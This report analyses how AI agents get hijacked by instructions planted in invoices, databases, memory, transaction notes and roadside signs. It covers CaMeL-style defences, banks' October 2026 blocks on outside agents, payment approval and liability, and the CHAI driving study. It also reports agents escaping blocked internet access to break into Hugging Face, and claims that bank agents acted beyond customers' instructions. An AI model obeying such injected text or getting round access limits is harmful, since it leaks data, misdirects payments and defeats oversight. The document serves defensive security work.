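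Peters-Gill and colleagues define the central guarantee, control-flow integrity, to mean that the agent's tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the plan has one branch for a bill that is due and another for a bill already paid, an untrusted document may determine which branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical version for a small programming language: changing data marked as untrusted can't change any value the system treats as trusted.

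The guarantee holds even if the reader treats everything it reads as true. It depends on the user being honest, so CaMeL would not have stopped the customers in Zhang's study or the attackers in FinVault. It also depends on the interpreter controlling every action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* illustrates the danger of leaving an action uncontrolled with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct internet access, but they sent their requests through a shared service for downloading software packages.

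The design makes agents less capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, without any attacks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. An ordinary agent can use a tool's output to choose its next step. CaMeL's planner has to write the program without access to that output, so it needs the format in advance and has to provide for every case.

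With GPT-5.5, a firm would accept this drawback to prevent attacks that never succeeded in the AgentDojo test. It could reasonably decline the defense for an agent that books restaurants. The defense looks more worthwhile for an agent that pays suppliers, because a thief can choose stronger attacks than the benchmark's, and paying invoices is a repetitive job that a planner should be able to program reliably.

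### Pay this invoice

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells such an agent to pay the plumber's invoice in her inbox, which is for £1,840. The agent would work as follows:

1. The planner writes a program that fetches the invoice, asks the reader for the amount and the account number, and makes one payment.
2. The interpreter fetches the invoice and gives it to the reader.
3. The reader returns £1,840 and an account number.
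4. The interpreter marks both values as coming from the invoice.
5. The policy for the payment tool decides whether to allow the payment.

If an attacker adds an instruction to the invoice to send him a second payment, the model that reads the invoice may well try to follow it. But that model has no payment tool, and the program contains only one payment, so the second payment can't happen.

Another attacker intercepts the email and replaces the plumber's account number with his own. This invoice contains no instruction. The planner writes the same correct program, the reader accurately returns the number on the page, and the owner's £1,840 goes to the attacker. The guarantee still holds, because the agent made the payment that the plan called for. The first attacker could have done the same by getting the reader to return a different account number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*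 acknowledges that false data can still enter a tool call after a system has separated instructions from data.

The policy could simply refuse any payment whose details come from a document. Nikolaou and colleagues write this rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at each point in a program:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient untrusted} \lor \text{amount untrusted})\big)$$

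AG means "at every point on every possible path", so whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. This rule blocks theft, but it also blocks legitimate transfers, such as paying a plumber's invoice, because invoices come from outside the firm. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL and their own system both blocked the same six harmless tasks. CaMeL completed only six of the 16.

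The best way to accept the plumber's number and reject the thief's is to compare the number on the invoice with the one the firm already has on file for that supplier. The owner named the plumber in her request, so the software can find the right record without relying on the invoice. If the numbers match, the payment goes ahead; otherwise the software holds it and alerts someone. Security engineers call this endorsement, because it lets a piece of untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose.

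Two of the AgentDojo studies used a cruder version of this check, a list of approved accounts. In *The Same Zero*, software refused any transfer to an account outside the six already known to the simulated bank. In *aiAuthZ*, a similar list lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. A general list is also weaker than a separate record for each supplier, because an attacker who is an approved supplier could put his own account number on the plumber's invoice and pass the check.

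A new supplier has no record to compare with, so someone at the firm has to confirm the account number through a separate channel, for instance by calling a phone number from the supplier's contract rather than the one on the invoice. A digital signature can show who sent the invoice, but if an attacker has taken over the supplier's email and signing software, the false account number will arrive with a valid signature. The owner's authorisation has a similar weakness. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of Google's protocol for payments by agents, found that an injection can produce a payment authorisation that is cryptographically valid but not what the user intended.

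Checking the supplier record doesn't catch an inflated amount, either. If the plumber quoted £1,840 and the invoice is for £2,840, the account number will still match. The firm can compare the amount with the quote or the purchase order, and a fixed limit would cap the loss when neither exists. A firm that already has these ordinary bookkeeping controls for its human staff could keep most of them.

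The planner might also omit the comparison from its program. CaMeLoT can detect this because it examines the whole program before running it, whereas CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time. A rule could require every path through the program to pass the account check before reaching a payment. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows it to the planner and requests a corrected program. In a simulated security department, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so this result shows what the extension adds but not how often a planner makes such mistakes. For a payment, it would be simpler to put the account check inside the payment tool, where no program can skip it.

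### Text that passes to another agent

A bank may well use one agent to read messages, another to make payments and a third to give them work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of this kind with GPT-5.2, and each agent used CaMeL separately. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction, and the coordinating agent passed the summary to an agent that could send messages.

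The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so its planner read the attacker's instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to him. Bankr made much the same mistake with Grok's reply.

The mistake was rare in the larger test, where giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every remaining success involved text that had passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if agents may freely pass on what they have read, any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text loses the guarantee, however well each agent protects itself.

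They repaired the design by giving agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering it. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner can't read. No attack succeeded against this version. Its completion rate on AssetOpsBench tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models.

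In the invoice example, the coordinating agent would send the payment agent a fixed instruction to pay a supplier, with the supplier's name, the amount and the account number as data. The payment agent would also receive a record that the amount and account number came from an invoice, so its policy could still require the account check. Without that record, the account number would appear to come from inside the firm.

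Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies on data, and they counted an attack as successful only if it achieved one of the benchmark's planted goals. The zero therefore doesn't mean the system would have caught a false account number.

### Instructions that stay in memory

The ElizaOS agents picked up their false memories in conversation, but an agent can also save one from a document it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which a researcher planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app through a document or website that the app read. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, and the user had no reason to connect this with something the app had read earlier.

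A bill-paying agent could suffer a less noticeable version of this attack. An email that appears to come from the owner's plumber says that he has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number as a fact about him. A month later, the owner asks the agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, which shows the same false number. If the agent checks the invoice only against its own memory, it won't detect the fraud because the numbers will match.

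CaMeL's records of origin would help only if the software stored them with each memory. If the agent saves a number from an email in March, the software should still treat it in April as a number from an email. The planner shouldn't read such memories, for the same reason it doesn't read the email.

The supplier file needs stronger protection because the account check relies on it. The agent should be able to read the file but not change it. When a supplier changes banks, an employee can phone the supplier to confirm the new account number, then enter it using a login the agent doesn't have.

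## Customer approval and outside agents in bank payments

A firm can keep its own agent away from the supplier file because it controls both the agent and the login. A bank has no such control when a customer gives his banking password to another company's assistant. In October 2026 several large US banks said they were turning these assistants away.

### The blocks of October 2026

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its users. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Charles Schwab and Citigroup described similar policies three days later, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Bank of America had meanwhile said it was limiting agents' access to consumer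 deposits, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Its unnamed sources said that some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of the customer's instructions. Reuters then confirmed part of the story, citing two people familiar with the matter who said that major banks were blocking agents from accounts and transactions. But the claim that agents had exceeded their instructions came from Axios, as IBTimes UK notes in *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

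That claim is the weakest part of the story. Morgan Stanley, which had begun blocking outside agents, told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." Neither news organisation reported a confirmed loss, according to Gulf News. A bank can see a login and a transfer but not the customer's instructions to the agent, so a transfer that looks odd to the bank may be what the customer asked for.

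Customers seem to have given most of the agents access themselves. Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that "in a lot of cases" customers had given an agent their username or password. Sharing a login usually breaks the bank's terms, but a banking source told Reuters that the resulting activity should not automatically be called unauthorised. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that other interactions suggested access without permission, but it gives no details.

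None of these reports describes an attacker manipulating an agent, and an agent that exceeds its instructions may just have misunderstood them. The October events are still relevant to manipulation because they show that customers had connected real bank accounts to general-purpose agents that read web pages and emails written by strangers.

The firms' policies differ more than the headlines suggested:

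| Firm | Outside agents that use a customer's login | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Share data such as balances through approved providers |
| Citigroup | Not allowed to log in or make transactions | Share limited data through certain approved providers |
| Bank of America | Restricted while the bank works out who is liable | Share balances through authorised connections |
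| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Use planned connections for balances and research |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's risk, though the bank may block them | Use an agent under terms effective 24 November |

The banks also had a financial concern. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, had warned that assistants could automatically move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, almost half of their combined annual earnings. A bank in this position would have a reason to keep agents out even if they were perfectly secure. The security concerns may still be valid, but this incentive is a reason to examine what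 each restriction protects.

### What an agent can do with a password

An agent that logs in with the customer's password can do everything the customer can. The National Law Review notes that such an agent has no limits of its own and leaves no separate audit trail, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent made a given transfer. Sharing the login also undermines multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. If the agent can read the customer's messages, it can read the code.

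Banks can recognise some of these logins. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm blocked "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, which is very few for a broker with millions of customers. He told reporters that people mostly weren't using agents this way for their finances, according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. That may be right, but his count includes only the agents that Schwab caught, not any that passed for customers.

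Banks already have a better arrangement for human helpers. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) allowed a customer to give another person a separate login, either to view an account or to view it and make transactions. If the helper's login leaked, the bank could cancel it without affecting the customer's own. An agent could have a similar login, and most of the banks are moving towards a view-only version.

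### Read-only access

An agent with read-only access can view an account but can't move money or change anything. Citi provides this access through open banking, in which a customer authorises another company to retrieve their data over a connection the bank controls. The agent never receives the customer's password. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already work similarly.

Schwab is developing connections that use the Model Context Protocol. An agent could retrieve balances and do research, but not start a transaction. As IBTimes UK explains, this restriction comes from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the protocol itself. Robinhood's trading agents use the same protocol with permissions that allow trades.

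Schwab's software will have no transfer function for a deceived agent to call, which is privilege separation at the account level. But a manipulated agent could still do harm in several ways.

If an agent that can read a customer's transactions can also browse the web or send email, an instruction hidden in a web page could make it leak them. The bank's restriction would not prevent this, because the data would leave through a different tool. A thief who knew when the customer gets paid, which builder he employs and how much he has in savings could write a much more convincing false invoice.

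A manipulated agent could also mislead the customer by reporting that a bill is overdue and giving a false account number for it. The customer then makes the payment himself, believing that his assistant has checked the bill against his account. He logs in from his usual phone, so the login looks normal to the bank.

Hostile text could also come from the account's own transaction records. A payment often carries a short message from the sender, so a stranger who knows the account number could send a small sum with an instruction to the agent in the message. None of the October reports mentions such an attack, but the possibility is a good reason to treat transaction descriptions as untrusted text.

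Mint makes the more general point that banks still have to control who can view the data. Read-only access to one account also doesn't limit what the agent can do elsewhere. An agent that can only read a customer's Citi balance may also hold a card number the customer gave it for shopping.

### Tying approval to one payment

If a customer wants an agent to pay for things, the payment system needs evidence that the customer approved each payment. A password is poor evidence because the same password would work for any other payment. European law has required more specific evidence for some years.

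Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which supplements the EU's main payments directive, a bank that authenticates an online payment must normally show the customer the amount and the payee. The customer's approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. Lawyers call this dynamic linking.

Suppose a customer approves €80 for a bookshop, and malicious software on his computer changes the order to €800 for someone else. The bank will reject the code, as it would if a manipulated agent altered the payment after he had approved it. But if the agent changed the payee before he approved it, the code would be valid for the thief's account. The rule then protects the customer only if he notices the wrong name or number on the screen.

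Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer a check of the payee's name against the account number before a transfer. The check helps with the intercepted plumber's invoice, because the thief's account is probably not in the plumber's name. It doesn't help if the thief has opened an account in a similar name or if the customer ignores the mismatch.

For convenience, the EU regulation lets a bank skip the full procedure for many small online payments, payments to recipients on a trusted list that the customer has approved, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. These are also the payments people would most like to hand over to an agent. As with the supplier file, the agent must not be able to edit the trusted list.

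### A purchase with signed authorisations

The EU rule assumes that a person is looking at a screen. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, is designed for purchases in which an agent shops for the customer, who may not be present when the purchase is completed. It relies on mandates, which are digital records signed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

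Take a customer who asks an agent to find him a two-person tent for no more than €150. If he stays to approve the purchase, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent searches shops and chooses a tent.
2. The shop draws up a cart with the exact item, price and delivery terms, and signs it.
3. The customer's device shows him the cart. He approves it with, for example, his fingerprint, and the device signs it with a key that the agent doesn't have.
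4. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.
5. The bank decides whether to allow the payment, and can ask him for more proof.
6. If he later disputes the purchase, the signed records show what the shop offered and what he accepted.

A customer who doesn't want to wait can sign an intent mandate at the start that sets out what the agent may buy, at what price and until when. The agent can then complete the purchase while the customer is asleep if the cart meets those conditions.

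The card networks have developed related schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has an agent sign its requests to a shop, so that the shop can distinguish a recognised agent from an unknown program. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token in place of the card number and ties it to that agent and to the customer's consent. A stolen token would be much harder to use than a stolen card number. Both schemes are good at identifying the agent making a purchase, but they can't detect whether a dishonest web page influenced its choice.

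A false product description can therefore defeat the purpose of the mandates without invalidating a signature. If text on a shop's page persuades the agent to recommend a poor tent at €149, the shop and the customer both sign an accurate cart, and the bank correctly accepts both signatures. *Whispers of Wealth* tested this kind of manipulation on a working shopping agent built with AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One attack changed how the agent ranked products, and another extracted sensitive data about the user. These results cover one agent and one fairly old model, and newer models may resist the same attacks. But the protocol doesn't require a resistant model, so the signatures would be just as valid with a weak one.

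It's also unclear how much of this will reach ordinary shoppers in its present form. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the competing protocols and found that in early 2026 AP2 was still a proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation. They considered the most mature to be the Machine Payments Protocol, written by the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. This protocol is mainly for software that pays other software for data and services, which leaves even less room for a person to approve each payment.

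### Approving the agent's summary

Human confirmation works only if the person sees the payment that will be made. A chat assistant that asks "Shall I pay the plumber £1,840?" shows the customer only its own description of the payment. If the assistant has taken a false account number from an invoice, the customer cannot catch the error because the description omits the account number. A manipulated assistant could also describe one payment and prepare another.

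The EU rule and AP2 both deal with this by having the bank or the customer's device, rather than the agent, display the payee and amount of the actual payment on the final screen. This works only if the agent cannot operate that screen. An agent that controls the customer's browser, reads his text messages and opens his banking app could approve its own requests, and the bank would receive the same evidence as if he had consented himself.

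Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has argued that a person should approve money leaving an account. Albu reports that the bank is also working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. Neither measure is much use unless the approval happens somewhere the agent can't access.

### Too many requests to read

Research on older approval prompts gives some idea of how carefully people read them. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the screen that used to list an app's permissions before installation on Android phones. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, both in an online survey of 308 people and in a laboratory study of 25. Just 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

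Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, then measured how people responded to more than 25 million real browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers' warnings differed in wording and in the number of clicks needed to ignore them. Firefox could also remember a user's earlier decision, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings.

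Payment prompts are probably easier to understand than either of these. Most people know what it means to send £1,840 to a plumber, and they have an obvious reason to care. But the difference between the browsers suggests that a bank can make its prompts more effective by designing them well and showing fewer of them. The Citigroup trader was shown hundreds of warnings, in a poorly designed prompt that allowed them all to be dismissed with one click.

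Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times a year, and one of the requests is fraudulent. A customer who properly reads one request in six has about a 17% chance of reading the fraudulent one. If the bank asks only about new payees and unusually large amounts, the customer might get 20 requests a year and could reasonably read them all. This works only if the fraudulent payment is among the 20. A false invoice in the name of a known supplier would trigger a request if the bank identifies payees by account number, but an inflated bill from a genuine supplier might not.

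PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* describes research that found consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. After many requests, however, they may tire of being asked and be tempted to give the agent general permission.

### Consent given in advance

Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy for financial agents. At the lowest level, the agent gives advice and a person acts on it. A supervised agent carries out pre-approved types of transactions and refers exceptions to a person. A delegated agent makes a broad range of transactions within set rules, and a person reviews them periodically. A fully autonomous agent works towards a general goal, and no one checks individual transactions. A customer who gets tired of approval prompts gives his agent more autonomy, perhaps without seeing this as a security decision.

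A narrow permission can be quite safe. The tent buyer risks at most €150, and only on a tent, if the software that checks the mandate can reliably tell what counts as a tent. "Keep my savings wherever the rate is best" is much more dangerous, because it could apply to everything he has and the agent has to find the payees itself from pages that anyone can write.

An instruction to find the best savings rate and move money there is close to the service that worries banks' finance departments. An agent that follows it would be an attractive target for a fake bank, which could advertise a 6% rate. The agent would be following the customer's instructions, and the customer would have approved both the search and the transfer. A fixed limit on the amount would reduce the loss. Requiring new accounts to be at insured banks, with ordinary software checking each bank against an official register,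 would prevent this particular fraud.

IBTimes UK notes that giving an agent access is different from approving everything it does afterwards. Someone who lets an assistant review his spending may not have realized it could make a transfer. AP2's intent mandate at least produces a signed record of the conditions he agreed to, which a shared password does not.

### When the customer is deceived as well

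All these measures depend on the customer rejecting a bad payment if he sees it clearly. But thieves routinely persuade people to approve bad payments. UK banks call this authorised push payment fraud, because the victim orders the transfer. In its *Annual Fraud Report*, UK Finance, the industry's trade body, put the losses for 2024 at about £451 million. Most cases were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive.

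The victims of these frauds saw the amount and often the payee's name before they approved the payment, so dynamic linking worked as designed. The frauds show that a customer's approval is weak protection when he and his agent believe the same false story, although the figures come from frauds against people and don't measure how much agents will add to the total. For example, if a fake shop deceives the agent, the customer sees a tent at a good price from a shop that his agent recommends.

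An agent might protect some customers from fraud. It could look up how long a shop has existed, compare its address with the official company register and complete these checks even under pressure to hurry, which many victims find difficult. But its recommendation could also make customers less suspicious than they would have been alone. Banks can test this by showing people the same fraudulent offer with and without an agent's endorsement and comparing how many approve it.

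For the largest payments, a delay may do more good than another approval prompt. An agent can easily wait, and the delay gives the customer time to ring the builder or talk to a relative, and the bank time to ask questions.

### Who pays for a bad transfer

In the United States, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the law considers a transfer unauthorised. Regulation E, the main rule for consumer accounts, covers transfers that someone other than the customer starts without the customer's authority and that don't benefit the customer. If the customer reports the problem promptly, the rule usually limits the loss to $50 or $500, depending on how quickly the customer acted.

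The rule has an exception for transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave his "access device". These count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Wells Fargo's May 2026 agreement includes a username and password in its definition of an access device. A customer who gives his password to a nephew therefore can't normally reclaim money from the bank when the nephew spends too much. If the rule treats an agent the same way, the customer can't normally reclaim money from the bank when the agent makes a mistake either.

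It is harder to say whether a transfer is unauthorised when an attacker manipulates the customer's agent. The official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. But an attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice never obtains the password. He gets an agent that legitimately holds it to make the transfer. A bank could argue that the customer supplied the login to the program that made the transfer. The customer could argue that the thief started the transfer without authority from anyone. It's not obvious which argument a court would accept, and lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026).

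JPMorgan's revised agreement provides that a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, according to the National Law Review, which dates the change to 1 January 2027. But More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that the agreement took effect on 27 October and bans outside services from using customers' logins. Dimon described the consequence as "a liability transfer".

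Citi updated its agreement in November to make customers responsible for what their outside agents do. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* interprets this as applying even if someone hacks the agent, and reports that Citizens and PNC made similar changes. Citi's own AI tools don't carry this extra liability. Ally Bank warned customers in an email that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause significant losses, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

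Wells Fargo's summary of its new terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that requests through an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you." The National Law Review describes the terms more strongly, saying they deem all transactions by agents authorised. The bank's May agreement already made customers responsible for transactions by human helpers, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

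That last condition matters because a bank's terms can't remove the protections in federal law. If a transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E, the online agreement can't shift the loss to the customer. The terms will have more effect where the law is unclear, and on customers who read them and decide not to complain. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, so the small firm with the bill-paying agent would depend much more on its contract with the bank.

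Britain has gone further in protecting people who approved a payment themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumer victims of authorised push payment fraud on domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost equally. The rule was written for people whom a thief had deceived, and it could be hard to apply when the thief manipulated only the software.

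It would make sense for whoever could have prevented the loss to bear at least some of it. The customer can choose an agent and set a limit, but he can't inspect how the agent handles a hostile web page. The bank can offer restricted access and hold suspicious payments. Only the agent's developer can make the agent harder to deceive, and the banks' new terms don't require the developer to pay anything. The customer could try to recover his money from the developer, but the developer's terms might exclude liability too.

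### Six banks' principles

Six banks publicly acknowledged this problem a month before the Axios report. On 22 September, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for purchases by agents. In their report, the banks called the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and complained that disputes processes leave out some of the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

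The banks worried about agents that ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into websites. They also warned that an agent might steer its user towards payment methods with weaker protection. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that the banks planned to discuss proposals with policymakers. These included disclosing when an agent takes part in a transaction, being more open about how agents make decisions, safeguarding customers' data, making systems work with one another, and letting customers and shops choose which services they use.

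Disclosure is probably the most useful of these for security. A bank can't apply a lower limit to agents' payments, or ask the customer to confirm them, unless it knows that an agent is making them. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy for this purpose. A criminal's program will not identify itself as an agent, so disclosure mainly helps banks deal with the kind in question here, legitimate agents that someone has manipulated. These would still identify themselves correctly while following a thief's instructions.

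The principles are promises and proposals from an industry with an interest in the outcome, and they don't settle who pays. They may also explain why Bank of America signed a document in favour of customer choice, then restricted agents three weeks later. The bank said the restriction would last while it developed liability rules.

### The case for letting agents in

A customer with $10,000 in a checking account earns $10 a year at 0.1% interest and would earn $330 at 3.3%. Few people move their money every time rates change, but an agent could do it for them. The $47 billion that the three largest banks might lose would mostly go to their customers. Agents could also help people who find banking websites hard to use because of poor eyesight or a disability, and who may now be giving their passwords to relatives.

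David Sacks, a technology investor, argued after the Axios report that banks should support agents that act on their users' instructions. Customers who share logins may be violating the bank's terms, he wrote, but "these are in no way cyberattacks." He cited American Express, whose customers can connect an account to Muse through an authorised link, restrict what Muse may do and later withdraw access. The Blaze reports that he considered read-only access a sensible interim step and wanted banks to be careful with agents that can make changes using the customer's login.

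Sacks and the banks both prefer a controlled connection to a shared password, but they differ on how soon such a connection should be able to move money. JPMorgan has given no date. Waiting is risky because a customer who wants an agent to pay his bills can still give it his password and hope the bank doesn't notice. A connection that allowed small payments to existing payees would be safer than sharing a password, and the bank could use it to learn how agents behave.

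Demand for full automation looks moderate so far. PYMNTS found that half of Americans had bought something with the help of AI, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. In another PYMNTS survey, 37% of the heaviest AI users already treated AI as their main tool for managing their finances. The agents that banks have been finding probably belong to these people.

US regulators have not decided how much say customers should have. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised. A federal court blocked its enforcement, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House budget office for review. The open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. Until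 a rule is final, banks can largely decide for themselves which outside agents to admit. JPMorgan is also developing its own tool to move customers' spare cash.

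## Printed signs that changed a driving model's decision

A vision-language model that helps drive a car may read a roadside sign and take its words into account when deciding what to do. A bank can block an outside agent at the login page, but a car that drives by camera has to look at whatever is beside the road, including a sign that a stranger recently put up.

In *CHAI* (published in October 2025 and later revised), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University tested whether a printed sign could change a driving model's decision. The attack is an indirect prompt injection printed on a sign. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine such as a car or a drone.

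### What the attacker needs

The attacker shows text to the vehicle's camera, for instance on a poster or a removable screen, without touching the vehicle or its software. The attacker can take the text away afterwards.

The attacker needs to know a fair amount about the target. Burbano and colleagues assume that he knows the vehicle's task and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and that he can send the model test images in advance but can't see its weights. They argue that companies often publish such prompts in product documentation or let them leak. These assumptions are plausible for a drone that runs on a rented chatbot, but less plausible for a car whose maker runs its own model on board and has no reason to let strangers query it.

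An automated search chose the wording and appearance of each sign by trying candidates on the target model. In one example, a sign telling the car to go ahead failed, but the same words succeeded after the researchers changed only the colours. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the wording matters most, but the appearance can decide the outcome, and the team doesn't fully understand why. A handmade sign designed without this search would probably have a lower success rate than those published.

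### Street photographs and a robot car

DriveLM is a research driving system that shows a vision-language model six pictures from around the car, asks it what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, and then asks for an action such as braking or turning left. Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's questions to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, whose weights anyone can download.

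The pictures came from nuScenes, a public collection recorded by a test car in city traffic. The researchers picked scenes in which a wrong decision could cause a collision with a pedestrian or another vehicle, and digitally inserted the sign. They ran the model on the original scenes eleven times and treated its most frequent answer as the correct one. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker had chosen in advance.

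With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time on the photographs used to design the sign and 81.9% of the time on other photographs. The second figure matters more because a real attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture as the car approaches.

The researchers then printed signs and tested them in a university corridor on a small robot car with one forward-facing camera. They put each sign either beside the robot's path or on another vehicle ahead of it. Here the attack counted as successful if the model wrongly told the car to proceed.

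| Test | Model | Attacker's chosen decision, no sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new photographs | GPT-4o | 2.08% | 81.92% |
| DriveLM, new photographs | InternVL | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | GPT-4o | 4.28% | 92.50% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | InternVL | 17.40% | 42.14% |

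InternVL followed the signs less often, but that doesn't make it safer, because on the street photographs it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign in view. The margins of error, up to 18 percentage points for InternVL in the corridor, are too wide to tell which position works better for the attacker.

The corridor test lacked a good control. For the runs without an attack, the researchers removed both the sign and the object it was attached to. A blank sign in the same place would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of the object. The object's presence probably doesn't explain the result, though, because a vehicle in the corridor is a reason to stop, and GPT-4o told the car to proceed far more often when the vehicle was there.

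### The model noticed the danger

In one corridor case, GPT-4o described the vehicle in front, read the sign correctly, and noted that the car could hit walls or objects if it moved forward. It then told the car to move forward, explaining that the sign suggested this was safe.

A sign also changed the model's decision for a street photograph showing people on a crossing. Without a sign, the decision was to brake, and the output mentioned the pedestrians. With a sign ordering a left turn, the decision was to turn left across the crossing, and the stated reason was that this followed the traffic signal. In another scene, the model's decision followed the attacker's sign even though a genuine stop sign was also in view.

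GPT-4o's explanation, like Grok's account of its own reply, is weak evidence of why it decided as it did. But in the corridor case it shows that the model had detected the hazard, so a sharper camera or better obstacle recognition would not have fixed the problem. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes this type of failure, in which the system reads the text correctly but wrongly treats it as a command.

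GPT-4o seems to have treated the sign telling it to go ahead as evidence that the road was clear, even though its own description of the scene contradicted this. A human driver understands such a sign as permission to go if the road is clear.

### How far the result reaches

The success rates for vehicles count decisions on individual images, so the 87.76% and 92.50% are not collision rates. UC Santa Cruz says the robot car was driving autonomously in the corridors, and Burbano and colleagues call the result closed-loop in one passage, but the researchers counted wrong commands, each given in response to a single frame from the robot's camera.

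The risk on the road depends partly on whether the model's errors are independent. Suppose a sign is in view for three seconds and the model makes two decisions a second, each with an 82% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all six decisions will be wrong on about 30% of approaches to the sign, and on the rest the model will call for the brakes at least once. If the first decision determines the other five, all six will be wrong on 82% of approaches. Photographs can't show which case is closer to the truth. The error rate could also be higher on the road because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a small error at one step changes what the machine sees next and can grow over time.

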